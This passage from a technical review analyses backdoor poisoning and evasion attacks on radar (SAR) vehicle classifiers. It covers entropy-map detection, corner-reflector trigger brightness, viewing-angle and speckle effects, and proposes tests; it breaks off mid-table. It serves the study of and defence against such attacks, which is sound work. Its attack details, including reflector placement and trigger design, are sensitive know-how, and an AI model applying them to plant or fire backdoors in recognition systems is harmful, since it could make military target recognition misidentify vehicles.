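The entropy map worked under favorable conditions. The marks were in every chip, indicated the class almost perfectly, and were in a region that the network would otherwise have ignored. A backdoor attacker might instead put a small trigger on the vehicle in 5% of the chips.

The rarity may be less of a problem for entropy than for most heat maps. Most heat maps explain the network's answer for one image, so a heat map of a clean chip cannot highlight the trigger. Entropy is calculated from the weights alone, and the weights have to contain the rule for the trigger even if the network is never given a triggered chip. Still, the network might learn a rare rule with a small α₂, which would give the pixel a low entropy, and a trigger of several pixels could spread its effect among them.

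The trigger's position on the vehicle is a more serious obstacle. Vehicle pixels have high entropy even in a network without a backdoor, and no pixel can exceed 0.69. If a vehicle pixel is at 0.6 without a trigger, a trigger could add at most 0.09. Even if one pixel stood out, an analyst would have little reason to suspect it, since a good classifier should rely on the vehicle. The map shows that a pixel matters but not which class it favors. The low resolution makes the trigger even harder to detect, because shrinking a chip from 128 by 128 pixels to 32 by 32 reduces a patch of 3 by 3 pixels to between one and four. The map, as Scharf and colleagues used it, would therefore probably miss such a trigger.

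They also knew where the marks were. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs with a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background tied to one class, and asked 200 people to judge the dog classifiers. When people had no hint about what to look for, the explanations did not help them notice the problem. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown marks. Neither study covers entropy maps, but a similar blind test mixing clean and poisoned tensor networks would be easy to run on MSTAR.

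Besides a single map, a tensor network could give a defender the correlations between pairs of inputs, which Felser and colleagues calculated separately for each class. A trigger of several pixels might appear as a group of vehicle pixels that are unusually strongly correlated in the target class only. A defender could also train a separate network on each class and compare their maps. *Unsupervised Recognition of Informative Features via Tensor Network Machine Learning* (2022) did this with handwritten digits, and the pixels chosen this way gave better accuracy than those chosen using the entropy of a single classifier. Nobody appears to have tried either method on a SAR backdoor.

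### Robustness as opposed to detection

Scharf and colleagues conclude that tensor networks are well suited to making SAR classification robust, but their poisoning experiments mainly show that a tensor network can make some kinds of poisoning visible. The networks learned the marks, and errors on clean chips rose almost eightfold when the mark was one altered pixel and nearly nineteenfold when it was an altered background.

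The 92.68% figure is arguably impressive for a network that could have relied on one pixel and ignored the vehicle. Wu and colleagues found that training a ResNet-18 on marked CIFAR-10 photographs lowered its accuracy on clean ones from 94.0% to 15.6%, and augmentation raised it to 79.7% at best. Even when they picked the pixels and colors at random, accuracy averaged only 51%.

But Wu and colleagues gave each class's mark its own position and an extreme color, while Scharf and colleagues used marks in eight shades of gray at a single position. MSTAR vehicles are also easier to classify than the objects in CIFAR-10, so a network may learn them well despite the shortcut. Training a ResNet-18 on the same altered chips would separate these explanations, but Scharf and colleagues leave comparisons with conventional methods to future work. They also give one accuracy figure per experiment, without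 the spread over repeated training runs.

The detection result could be useful even to someone who prefers a conventional network. Because the marks are in the data, they could train a tensor network on a suspicious dataset just to check its entropy map, then train a different classifier. This wouldn't help a customer who receives a finished convolutional network without its training images.

Compression is another possible defense. Scharf and colleagues compressed the network trained on unaltered chips by discarding its smallest α values, and it still scored 97.11% at about 47% of its original size. If a network stores the rule for a rare trigger in small α values, compression might remove the backdoor, much as fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate. It would probably not remove the single-pixel mark, because the mark has high entropy and so neither of its α values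 is small. Scharf and colleagues did not report compressing either poisoned network.

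## Whether real objects could produce the simulated triggers

The marks that Scharf and colleagues added to MSTAR chips existed only as pixel values, which was enough for an experiment on detecting altered data. To set off a backdoor with an object on the ground, an attacker needs one whose radar image the network will recognize as the trigger. There is much less evidence that such objects exist than the titles of some papers suggest.

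### Drawn, simulated and measured triggers

How to interpret an attack's success rate depends on where the trigger came from. If the trigger was added directly to the image, like a white square or the optimized noise of *CMo-IABA*, a high success rate shows that a network can learn the pattern, but not that a real object could produce it in a radar image.

To simulate a trigger, a researcher starts with a description of an object, calculates its echo with a scattering formula or a ray-tracing program, and forms an image from that echo. If the attack succeeds, the network has learned a pattern that a radar might record, as long as the simulation left out nothing important.

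A measured trigger is a radar recording of a real object, so it includes effects that nobody thought to simulate. The most convincing recording would show the object mounted on the vehicle, because a reflector recorded on bare ground and pasted into a vehicle's chip lacks the echoes that bounce between the reflector and the vehicle.

In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) review attacks that use reflectors or other materials against SAR classifiers, and state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and its revised text cites a web page accessed on October 6, 2026. The statement concerns attacks on recognition models, though armed forces have long used corner reflectors as decoys. It covers the open literature, so secret military tests could exist. Lemeire and colleagues put the word "simulated" in the name of their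 own method, and point out that researchers in the field speak of "physical adversarial attacks" despite the lack of physical demonstrations.

### A backdoor has to work twice

An object used in an evasion attack has to work only once, when the radar images the vehicle, but a physical backdoor can fail at two stages. The trigger must first enter the training data in a form that the network learns to associate with the target label. Later, an object must produce a radar image close enough to what the network learned.

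An attacker who digitally poisons the training data has full control over the labels and the trigger's position and brightness, but the data then includes no radar image of the real object.

Goodwin and colleagues raised the possibility that the attacker could instead put reflectors on vehicles while someone else's radar is collecting training data. The network would then learn from real echoes, so errors in a simulation would no longer matter, although the ground, the radar and the direction of view may still differ when the network is used. But the labels will normally be correct, which makes a trigger harder to learn, and the attacker has to put the reflectors on trucks during collection to make a tank pass for a truck later.

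Physical poisoning may also require many reflectors. To match the 150 poisoned chips in the earlier made-up example with correct labels, an attacker would need reflectors in half of the 300 truck images.

These two plans need different experiments:

| Trigger in the training chips | Trigger in the test chips | What a high success rate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Computed | Computed | The network can learn the computed pattern |
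| Computed | Measured | An object can set off a backdoor planted on a computer |
| Measured | Measured | Objects present during data collection can plant a backdoor that works later |

If the test chips are measured, the researcher also has to run the unpoisoned network on them, because a real reflector may affect its output differently than a simulated one does.

### How strong an echo a corner reflector returns

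There is no doubt that a real object can make a bright point in a SAR image. The doubtful part is whether an object of practical size would be bright enough next to a vehicle. For a corner reflector with three triangular plates, textbooks give the greatest radar cross-section as

σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)

where a is the length of the edges along which the plates meet and λ is the wavelength. At MSTAR's frequency of 9.6 GHz, the wavelength is 3.12 centimeters. A reflector with edges of 30 centimeters therefore has

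σ = 4π · 0.3⁴ / (3 · 0.0312²) ≈ 35 m²

The three plates contain only 0.135 square meters of metal. The cross-section is much larger because it compares the echo with that of an object that scatters energy evenly in all directions, while a corner reflector sends most of the energy back in a narrow beam. Because the cross-section depends on the fourth power of the edge length, halving the edges reduces it to a sixteenth, or about 2 square meters. The formula also assumes that the radar looks straight into the corner and that the plates meet at exact right angles.

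Skolnik's textbook *Introduction to Radar Systems* lists a typical radar cross-section of about 100 square meters for a car, roughly three times the reflector's 35. In a SAR image, however, the car's echo is spread over many resolution cells, while the reflector's falls mostly within one. A car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide covers 90 cells of 30 by 30 centimeters, which would average roughly 1 square meter each.

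This average understates how strong the reflector's echo would have to be to stand out, because a few scattering centers produce most of a vehicle's echo. The relevant comparison is with those centers, which a figure for the whole vehicle doesn't allow.

Because MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale, Lemeire and colleagues had to assume how bright a reflector would be compared with a vehicle. They assumed that a reflector with 30-centimeter edges, viewed from its best direction, would be half as bright as the brightest pixel of a typical vehicle. They calculated the vehicle value by averaging the brightest pixels of all the classes, each at its brightest angle. Since they chose the ratio themselves, their simulated images can't show how bright a real reflector would be compared with a vehicle.

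The paper's diagram also shows a reflector with square plates, which has nine times the cross-section of a triangular one with the same edge length, or about 313 square meters. If "half as bright" refers to the pixel's magnitude, the vehicle's brightest pixel would correspond to four times that, about 1,250 square meters. This is possible, because vehicles have flat sides, and a flat metal plate of one square meter directly facing the radar has a cross-section of nearly 13,000 square meters. But if the assumption about the vehicle is right, a triangular reflector would reach only a sixth of the brightest pixel's magnitude instead of half.

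When Peng and colleagues raised or lowered the amplitude of scatterers that had fooled a network, the fooling rate fell either way, so a reflector can be too bright as well as too faint. A backdoor might work with a fainter object, because training can make the network respond to it, but the network would still have to distinguish that object from the vehicle's own bright spots.

### Shapes, absorbers and coatings

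An object's shape determines where it reflects the radar's energy. A tilted metal plate reflects it away from the radar, a corner sends it back, and a curved surface spreads it over many directions. Absorbing materials turn part of the incoming wave into heat. One that removes 90% of the power reduces the echo's amplitude to about a third. A coating can also change how much a surface reflects, and roughness scatters the reflection over more directions. Changing only the color of the paint would have no effect, since the radar doesn't record color.

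A backdoor trigger needs to look similar on every vehicle. A reflector adds a similar spot to any vehicle, but an absorber weakens spots that are already there, and these differ between a tank and a truck. Covering the brightest corner of each vehicle would therefore leave no common pattern for a network to learn. A dark patch of fixed shape on bright ground might work better, but absorbers usually perform well only over a limited range of frequencies and angles.

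Changing a vehicle's surface is better suited to hiding it. In *SAR-AE-SFP*, Cui and colleagues divided a computer model of a vehicle into small surface elements and gave each one a mixture of two reflection strengths:

F_new = (1 − k) · F_vehicle + k · F_ground

The surface is unchanged when k is 0 and reflects like the ground when k is 1. The search adjusts k across the elements so that the vehicle blends into its surroundings and the classifier makes mistakes. A backdoor trigger has to do nearly the opposite, because the network must be able to detect it.

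*SAR-PATT* (2024) describes an attack on the same kind of surface model, made up of small triangles. The triangles are only a computer representation of the vehicle, not triangular reflectors. The method first searches for changes to the simulated echoes that fool a classifier, then looks for a scattering coefficient between 0 and 1 for each affected triangle that would produce a similar change. The "physical world" results in *SAR-PATT* come from images that the RaySAR simulator generated with the changed coefficients.

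Even in simulation, the attack was less effective when it changed the vehicle's surface coefficients instead of changing the echoes directly. Averaged over six networks, the error rate fell from 99.0% to 97.9% on images of a car and from 77.1% to 67.0% on images of a jeep. A large triangle can produce several echoes, which must all share one coefficient, and the jeep's model had the fewest triangles of the three vehicles in the study. A real vehicle would probably be harder still, because someone would have to treat many small patches separately, and the simulator doesn't identify materials that have the coefficients it uses.

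*SAR-PATT* suggests weakening the echo with absorbers such as carbon fibers and strengthening it with corner reflectors, but tests neither. Corner reflectors are an awkward substitute for a higher scattering coefficient because they stick out from the surface and return energy mainly in certain directions. Lemeire and colleagues add that the simulator needs hard-to-find data on material properties. They also mention attacks using electronically controlled surfaces, which change their reflection in response to the radar signal, but consider the technology immature.

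The fooling rates in *SAR-PATT* have another weakness. Of the classifier's 13 classes, the three under attack (a car, a jeep and a van) were simulated, while the other ten consisted of measured MSTAR images. The networks could have learned to tell simulated images from measured ones. If most errors only confused the three simulated vehicles with one another, the fooling rates would be weak evidence about real vehicles. The article doesn't break the errors down by class.

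### Indirect evidence from evasion attacks

Evasion studies offer more data on simulated objects than backdoor studies do. None of those in the table used a real object.

| Study | Simulated change | Test images and networks | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | One, two or three scatterers | 1,000 MSTAR chips, eight networks | 53.7%, 77.1% and 87.2% |
| *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, 2023 | One to three scatterers, on the vehicle only | 100 MSTAR chips, nine networks | Shown only in a chart |
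| *SAR-PATT*, 2024 | Different surface properties | Simulated images of three vehicles, six networks | 67.0% to 97.9%, depending on the vehicle |
| Lemeire and colleagues, 2025 | Four corner reflectors | MSTAR chips, one network (AConvNet) | 69.1% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because Peng and colleagues designed scatterers for one chip at a time, while Lemeire's team used one arrangement of reflectors for many directions of view. But the studies became more realistic in some respects, and it is possible to trace how this made the attacks less effective.

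In a smaller test with a single scatterer, Peng and colleagues varied the position where the search began. The scatterer fooled the networks 45.6% of the time when the search started on the vehicle or in its shadow, 34.0% when it could start anywhere in the chip, and 20.9% when it started in the background. The most successful option thus included positions in the shadow, where a real reflector would be of little use.

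*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* deals with this by keeping scatterers on the vehicle. The search scores each scatterer's position, and the score is highest on the vehicle and falls steeply outside it, which pulls back any scatterer that drifts off. The attack was much more successful than Peng's under the same restriction, but the comparison favored it because Peng's method searched without the restriction, and the experimenters then deleted every scatterer that had landed off the vehicle. A fairer test would have let Peng's method search only on the vehicle.

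Lemeire and colleagues replaced the general formula for scattering centers with a calculation for an actual corner reflector. It adds up the contributions of 15 paths that a wave can take, bouncing off the plates one, two or three times. The calculation builds on a 1995 model whose predictions agreed closely with measurements of real reflectors, so the simulated echo of the reflector by itself is fairly well supported.

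It is less certain that the reflectors would produce the simulated trigger when combined with a vehicle. The simulation leaves out waves that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, and it doesn't check whether the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. It also omits rough surfaces and deviations from the planned flight path. Reflectors at some of the computed positions might obstruct the vehicle's moving parts or sensors. If the vehicle moved relative to its background, the reflectors might need adjusting again.

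In the same study, the network made errors on only 7.4% of the images when the four reflectors were placed at random, against 69.1% with the optimized arrangement. Conspicuous bright points were therefore not enough to confuse this network. An evasion attacker has to find a position where the network is weak.

A backdoor attacker has more freedom than an evasion attacker, because poisoned training can create the weakness that the attack exploits. An object that rarely fools an ordinary network could therefore still be a good trigger, so the evasion rates are weak evidence of how well a physical backdoor would work.

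### Designed on synthetic images, tested on measured ones

An attack planned in simulation depends on the simulation being accurate enough. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this dependence for evasion attacks. It used SAMPLE, a US Air Force dataset with 1,345 measured images of ten types of vehicle, each paired with a synthetic image of the same vehicle from the same direction.

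They trained a ResNet-18 on the synthetic images and used it to compute small changes that would cause errors. They then added each change to the matching measured image and ran the altered images through eleven networks trained on measured images. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a ResNet-18 trained on measured images.

All six attack methods in this comparison lost between 41% and 52% of their success when the attacker had only synthetic data. The best average success rate fell from 79.5% to 42.5%. Random noise of the same maximum strength caused errors on less than 0.2% of the images, so strength alone does not explain the success of the weakened attacks.

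The team recovered part of the loss by adjusting the synthetic-trained network so that the changes it produced for an image stayed similar when they added noise to that image. This raised the success rate of one standard method from 25.0% to 47.4% without using measured data.

They also tested three simulated scatterers on 100 images and four networks. The scatterers succeeded 26.3% of the time, or 35.3% after the adjustment, compared with 87.2% in the 2022 study. Most of the difference may come from switching networks, which alone lowered the rate to 25.7% in 2022, when Peng and colleagues used measured images throughout. The datasets differ, and the 2024 study has no run in which the scatterers were designed on measured images, so the effect of using synthetic data on their success rate remains unknown.

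The experiment switched from synthetic to measured vehicle images but kept the added pattern identical, pixel for pixel. It therefore doesn't test whether a real reflector would activate a backdoor trained with a computed trigger. An attacker who poisons measured chips and later places a reflector in the scene uses real vehicles both times, but the trigger changes from a computed pattern to the radar return of a physical object.

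Another result in the 2024 study is closer to that situation, and shows that a network can recognize simulated objects almost perfectly but often fail to recognize the real ones. The ResNet-18 trained on synthetic images recognized more than 99.9% of the synthetic vehicles but only 66.5% of the measured ones. Two other networks recognized 58.3% and 45.6% of the measured vehicles.

This might affect a trigger less, because a corner reflector is far simpler than a tank and easier to simulate accurately. When Peng and colleagues added random noise to the synthetic training images, accuracy on measured vehicles rose from 66.5% to 90.9%. Noise in the victim's training might similarly help the network respond to a real reflector as it would to the simulated trigger, unless the noise disrupts the backdoor, as augmentation is meant to do in *DACO-BD*. Finding out which effect is stronger would require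 an experiment with measured reflectors.

### SLICY as a check on simulation

The MSTAR collection already includes some of the necessary measurements. Besides vehicles, it covers a metal test object called SLICY, which combines simple reflectors such as flat plates, cylinders and corners. Its makers built it to known dimensions so that researchers could test their algorithms on an object whose echoes they understood.

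A researcher could calculate SLICY's image from its dimensions and check the position, width and relative brightness of the simulated spots against the measurements. If an ASCM simulation can't reproduce SLICY's corner reflector, there is little reason to trust it for a trigger. Good agreement would support the simulation of the reflector, but not of how the reflector interacts with a vehicle.

Measurements of SLICY might also replace Lemeire's assumption about brightness. The same radar recorded SLICY and the vehicles, so researchers could measure the ratio between the echo of a known reflector and the brightest spot on a tank. They would first have to check that the processing put both sets of images on the same scale.

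A researcher could also run a limited backdoor test by poisoning a network with a simulated corner reflector, then testing it on vehicle chips that contain the measured echo of SLICY's corner. This would expose the network to a real reflector's echo for the first time, at almost no cost. If the success rate fell far below that of the simulated trigger, claims that the trigger is physically realizable would look doubtful. A high success rate would be weaker evidence for those claims, since the vehicle and the reflector would still come from separate recordings.

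*SAR-PATT* uses SLICY only as one of the 13 classes that the networks had to recognize, alongside the tanks and trucks. It compares simulated and real images only by placing examples side by side. SLICY's dimensions are known, so it would have allowed a much stricter test of the simulator than vehicles do.

But SLICY stood alone on the ground. Learning how a reflector's echo changes on a tank's hull requires mounting one there and measuring the echo. A radar test chamber would be enough to measure the echoes that bounce between the reflector and the hull. Testing the whole chain, including the effects of flight-path errors and the surrounding ground, would require an aircraft. Cui and colleagues prefer simulation partly because it is cheaper and avoids real-world uncertainties, but a physical trigger has to work despite those uncertainties.

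## How viewing angle changes a trigger

A radar can view a vehicle from any side, and an attacker who mounts a reflector on the vehicle usually can't control which. The reflector's bright spot changes position and strength with the viewing direction, and sometimes the vehicle hides it, so even a simulation that perfectly predicts the reflector's image from one direction doesn't show how it will look from another. A trigger drawn on finished image chips avoids these problems because it can look the same in every chip.

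### Where the spot appears

Take a reflector mounted two meters from the center of a vehicle. When the vehicle turns by an angle β, the reflector travels along part of a circle, and the straight-line distance between its old and new positions is

d = 2r · sin(β/2)

with r = 2 meters. For a turn of 90°, d is about 2.8 meters. If the pixels are 0.2 meters apart, roughly the spacing in MSTAR, the reflector's position in the image moves by 14 pixels.

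A trigger that keeps the same pixel position in every chip represents an object that is always, for example, two meters to the right of the vehicle's center as the radar sees it. An object mounted on the vehicle wouldn't behave this way, so somebody would have to move the object around the vehicle to match each new viewing direction. If the recognition system rotates every chip to a common vehicle heading before classifying it, a mounted reflector does stay in one place, although its brightness still varies and shadows point in different directions.

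Experiments with photographs suggest that this movement could weaken the trigger, although a convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole chip and so may recognize a spot it learned in one place when the spot appears in another. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai et al., 2021) showed that backdoors trained with an unchanging trigger are vulnerable to differences in the trigger's position or appearance at test time. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven triggers on face recognition. The weakest was an earring, and its success rate fell as it moved off the face. A reflector on a vehicle at least moves with the vehicle's own bright spots, but those spots also change with the angle.

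### Height and shadow

The top of a tall object appears shifted toward the radar because the top is closer to the radar than the base is, an effect called layover. For an object at height h, the shift along the line of sight is h · sin ψ, where ψ is the depression angle. A vehicle of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan ψ on flat ground.

| Depression angle | Shift of a reflector 2 m above the ground | Shadow behind a vehicle 2 m high |
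|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.52 m | 7.5 m |
| 17° | 0.58 m | 6.5 m |
| 45° | 1.41 m | 2.0 m |

The usual MSTAR split, with training images at 17° and test images at 15°, barely tests the effect of the reflector's height, because its shift differs by only 7 centimeters, about a third of a pixel, between the two angles. Between 17° and 45°, the shift differs by 83 centimeters, or four pixels.

Distances along the ground also shrink in the image as the radar looks down more steeply, by a factor of cos ψ. Suppose the reflector is two meters above the ground and two meters behind the vehicle's center, as seen from the radar. It appears 1.41 meters beyond the ground point under the center at 15°, and 1.33 meters beyond it at 17°. At 45° the shifts from the reflector's height and from its position behind the center cancel, so it appears at the same range as that point.

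Depression angle may also determine whether an object is visible to the radar at all. A small reflector lying on the ground four meters behind the vehicle is in shadow at 15° and 17°, but in full view at 45°. A turret or cab can hide a reflector on the vehicle at some headings.

The two-degree difference between the usual training and test images can still affect a real reflector's brightness. Doerry (2008) explains in *Reflectors for SAR Performance Testing* that a raised reflector can produce a second echo by way of the ground, and the two echoes again differ in range by h · sin ψ. If the radar cannot separate them, they interfere. At MSTAR's wavelength, a reflector one meter above flat ground brightens and fades about twice between 17° and 15°.

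If the radar looks straight into the reflector and the ground reflects perfectly, Doerry calculates a gain of at most 1.34 decibels and a loss of at most 1.58. He expects larger swings when the radar looks from lower angles. Rough ground would reduce the effect. A bright patch that a researcher adds to image chips doesn't fluctuate like this, so researchers can't learn from testing such a patch at 15° whether the fluctuation would matter.

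### How wide a corner reflector's response is

A corner reflector with three triangular plates responds over a fairly wide range of directions, which is one reason engineers use it to test radars. According to Doerry, it returns at least half of its maximum power over nearly 50° of heading and about 40° of elevation. Doerry quotes a useful cone of 23° for reflectors with square plates, narrower than the 40° for triangular ones.

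The reflector turns with the vehicle, so its spot moves and fades at the same time. The table shows this for a triangular reflector that is two meters from the vehicle's center and initially faces the radar directly. The power figures come from Doerry's formula for waves that bounce off all three plates.

| Vehicle turns by | Spot moves by | In pixels of 0.2 m | Power compared with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
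| 10° | 0.35 m | 2 | 90% |
| 20° | 0.69 m | 3 | 63% |
| 30° | 1.04 m | 5 | 29% |
| 40° | 1.37 m | 7 | 4% |
| 90° | 2.83 m | 14 | Almost none |

The radar would therefore never record the full 14-pixel movement with a single corner reflector, because the spot fades out about halfway through. A sphere looks the same from every direction, but one with a 30-centimeter radius has a radar cross-section of only 0.28 square meters, less than a hundredth that of the corner reflector with 30-centimeter edges in the earlier example.

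The depression angle affects brightness less. A triangular reflector that stands level points about 35° above the horizontal. By the same formula, it returns 47% of its maximum power to a radar at a depression angle of 15°, 55% at 17° and 86% at 45°.

The fading isn't always smooth. In some alignments, waves that bounce off only two plates dominate the echo. *Radar polarimeter measures orientation of calibration corner reflectors* describes measurements of this effect at a dry lake in California, and warns that two-bounce and three-bounce echoes have very different radar cross-sections. A trigger simulated as a spot of fixed shape doesn't include this effect.

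### SAIPAS and reflectors for every heading

Lemeire and colleagues tried to account for changes of heading in SAIPAS, their simulated attack with corner reflectors. It is an evasion attack, not a backdoor. The attacker knows the network and the radar's technical specifications but not the direction from which the radar will view the target.

The usual configuration has four reflectors facing directions 90° apart. Each responds over about 90° of heading, so one of them is in view from any side if nothing blocks it. A search then chooses their positions and orientations. It maximizes the classifier's average loss over N images of the same vehicle from different directions:

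(1/N) Σ ℓ( f(x_n + s_n(Θ)), y )

where x_n is the chip from direction n, s_n is the simulated image of the reflectors from that direction, y is the vehicle's true class, and Θ contains the reflectors' positions and orientations. The important feature is that Θ is the same for every n. Peng and colleagues had instead computed new scatterers for every chip, which would require the attacker to know the radar's direction in advance.

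For each direction, the program calculates how strongly each reflector responds at its angle to the radar. It then simulates the pulses that a radar would record along a straight path and processes them into an image. MSTAR vehicles are often slightly off center, so the program locates the vehicle before adding the image to an MSTAR chip. Otherwise, the reflectors would appear at different places on the vehicle from one chip to the next. A box around the brightest pixels is not a reliable way to locate the vehicle, because it may contain only the side that faces the radar.

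The paper's first version, from November 2025, called the method SAAIPAA and gave some numbers that differ from those in the 2026 revision. The table shows the revised numbers for AConvNet.

| What the attacker knows about the radar's direction | Reflectors | Images used to choose the arrangement | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact direction | 1 | One | 99.2% |
| The direction to within 45° either way | 1 | One | 47.3% |
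| Nothing | 4 | Views 90° apart | 37.0% |
| Nothing | 4 | More closely spaced views | 69.1% |

The 99.2% comes from testing each arrangement on the same image the search used. The drop to 47.3% shows how misleading such a test can be for an object that has to work from several directions. One reflector might still do better over a range of 90°, because the search had only one image to work with. Four reflectors did much better when the search had more views, even though usually just one of them was visible at a time.

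In the first version, the team searched using views at various spacings and tested the results on views 2.5° apart. With a spacing of 10°, the attack worked nearly as well on the new views as on those used in the search. Lemeire and colleagues say this is because the image changes smoothly over small turns and the networks had learned to tolerate small rotations. The networks were trained on randomly rotated chips, so a network trained without them might respond differently. Using eight reflectors, two of them visible from any heading, raised the rate from 65.8% in the first version to 88.3%.

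The paper averages the rates and doesn't break them down by heading. An arrangement that works 69% of the time overall could be reliable from the front and useless from the side. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring shadows and obstructions may overstate the range of headings over which the reflectors work. The simulation also places reflectors on the ground plan without a height, so it omits layover, even though the reflectors may be on top of the vehicle. This would misplace a reflector two meters above the ground by two or three pixels at 15° and by seven at 45°.

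### What carries over to backdoors

The limits on what the radar can detect apply to backdoor triggers as well as evasion attacks. In the earlier made-up example, the attacker altered 150 training chips. If those chips cover all headings evenly and the trigger is one realistically simulated corner reflector, the reflector appears in about 38 of them, and at half power or more in only about 21. The roughly 112 chips without the reflector still have a false label, so the network learns nothing about the trigger from them and its clean accuracy may fall.

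Mounting a single corner reflector on the vehicle also limits the attack success rate. Over all headings, the rate can't be much above 25% plus the share of the remaining chips that the network would label as the target class anyway. A faithful simulation of one such reflector therefore can't produce a success rate of 95% over a full circle of headings.

Four reflectors would remove that limit but make the trigger harder to learn. As the vehicle turns, one reflector fades out and another appears elsewhere on it, so the network has to associate several patterns with the target label, and each pattern appears in only a fraction of the altered chips. The network might instead learn a cruder rule, that any extra bright point near a vehicle means "truck", which would work from every heading.

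SAIPAS is an evasion attack, so its success rates don't apply to backdoors. A backdoor might need less careful placement than SAIPAS because poisoning can create a weakness rather than find one that already exists from every direction, but nobody appears to have tested this.

The trigger's dependence on viewing angle can also help the defender. If the model labels a tank as a truck on one pass and as a tank on a second pass from another heading, the inconsistency is a reason to look more closely. It doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because models without one also label the same target inconsistently.

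### Angles in the backdoor studies

None of the SAR backdoor and poisoning studies is known to have varied its trigger with the viewing angle. Hou and colleagues used a predefined bright patch of 3 by 3 pixels and don't describe changing its position, brightness or shape with the vehicle's heading. Their MSTAR image counts largely match the usual split between 17° and 15° depression angles, and they don't report results by angle. Their persistent attack succeeded about 98% of the time under plain averaging, far more often than an attack using a single mounted corner reflector could over all headings.

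The abstract of *CMo-IABA* by Zeng and colleagues doesn't mention viewing angle. Scharf and colleagues split their data randomly, so their test chips had the same mixture of angles as the training chips. This suited their purpose of detecting altered data, but it didn't test whether a mark survives a change of view.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues are the most likely to have considered viewing angle, because they derive their triggers from the attributed scattering center model (ASCM), but it is unclear whether they did. Using the model isn't enough, since it describes a single radar pass. To represent an object on a vehicle that may face any direction, a researcher would have to recalculate the scattering center's position and amplitude for each new heading.

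### A test across angles

An adequate test would train the network on clean chips from all headings and depression angles, but on triggered chips from only some of them. If the clean chips were also limited, the network might misclassify a tank at 45° because it hadn't been trained on one from that angle, and the researcher couldn't distinguish this from an effect of the trigger.

A researcher could test the effect of heading by adding the trigger to training chips taken at 17° depression in every other 30° sector, then measuring the attack success rate in the sectors between. A harder test would add the trigger only to training chips from one half of the circle of headings and measure the success rate in the other half. To test the effect of depression angle, the test chips should include 30° and 45°, although MSTAR has images at those angles for only a few of its vehicles.

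The trigger has to represent an object, or set of objects, at a fixed place and height on the vehicle. The researcher would calculate its image for each chip from the recorded heading and depression angle, and leave it out wherever the vehicle would hide it from the radar. It would help to run the same test with a patch at a fixed pixel position. If the patch works everywhere and the mounted object fails in the new sectors, a physical trigger would work less well than the usual experiments suggest.

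Two success rates are useful. The rate over all triggered vehicles, including those whose trigger is out of view, indicates how often the object would work in practice. The rate over only the chips in which the trigger is visible indicates whether the network recognizes it from new angles. For both rates, the researcher should also run an unpoisoned network on the same chips, sector by sector, because a bright spot may cause more errors at some headings than at others even without a backdoor.

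MSTAR has enough images for a rough breakdown by heading. The test set that Hou and colleagues used has about 2,230 chips outside a typical target class, or roughly 186 per 30° sector if the headings are evenly spread. A success rate of 50% in one sector would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, small enough to reveal a large drop. Researchers could repeat the test with a real reflector by mounting it on a parked vehicle and circling the vehicle with an aircraft, once at a shallow depression angle and once at a steep one.

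## How speckle affects a trigger

Even when a reflector keeps the same angle to the radar, its brightness can vary from image to image because its pixel also contains some ground. The ground's echo is speckle, which varies widely and can mask a weak trigger.

### Where speckle comes from

A patch of grass 30 centimeters across contains a great many small reflectors, mostly blades and stones. Each returns an echo with its own amplitude a_k and phase φ_k, and the radar records only the sum:

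c = Σ a_k · exp(iφ_k)

At MSTAR's frequency, the phase goes through a full cycle every 1.6 centimeters of distance, so the phases within one cell are effectively random. In one cell the echoes happen to reinforce each other, and in the next they mostly cancel, although the grass is the same. If there are many echoes of similar strength, the intensity I = |c|² follows an exponential distribution with mean μ:

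p(I) = (1/μ) · exp(−I/μ)

The standard deviation of this distribution equals its mean. On perfectly uniform ground, about 10% of the cells have less than a tenth of the average intensity, and 5% have more than three times the average.

An image formed from one such recording is single-look. Averaging L independent looks at the same ground gives a Gamma distribution, which Hou and colleagues use to model speckle. Its standard deviation is μ/√L, where μ is the mean, so averaging four looks halves the fluctuation.

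Researchers often describe speckle as multiplicative noise. *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an evasion study, models the intensity of a single-look pixel as a fixed reflectivity times a random number from an exponential distribution, cut off at an upper limit. This works well for uniform ground, where fluctuations are proportional to brightness, but badly for a corner reflector or a bright spot on a vehicle, where one or a few scattering centers dominate the cell. A single strong echo has nothing of similar strength to interfere with, so it stays nearly steady, but the multiplicative model makes it fluctuate as much as grass does, relative to its brightness.

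Unlike camera noise, speckle would be the same if a radar repeated exactly the same pass over undisturbed ground. New speckle appears when the viewing direction changes. With MSTAR's settings, a change of about three degrees is enough, the same range of angles used to form one image.

### A reflector on speckled ground

Someone who draws a trigger on a finished chip works on top of speckle that is already fixed, and can write the same pixel values into every image. A real reflector's echo s combines with the clutter c, the echo of the ground in its cell, before the computer takes the magnitude:

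|c + s|² = |c|² + |s|² + 2 Re(c s*)

where s* is the complex conjugate of s. The cross term, 2 Re(c s*), is positive when the two echoes reinforce each other and negative when they cancel. It changes whenever the speckle does.

Let the clutter have a mean intensity of 1 and the trigger an intensity of S. The cross term averages to zero, so the mean total intensity is 1 + S. The clutter alone contributes a variance of 1 and the cross term contributes 2S, for a total of 1 + 2S. The relative fluctuation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore √(1 + 2S) / (1 + S).

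Peng and colleagues, as described earlier, added magnitudes instead. The table compares the two calculations on uniform ground.

| Trigger intensity S | Echoes combined: mean | Echoes combined: relative fluctuation | Magnitudes added: mean | Magnitudes added: relative fluctuation |
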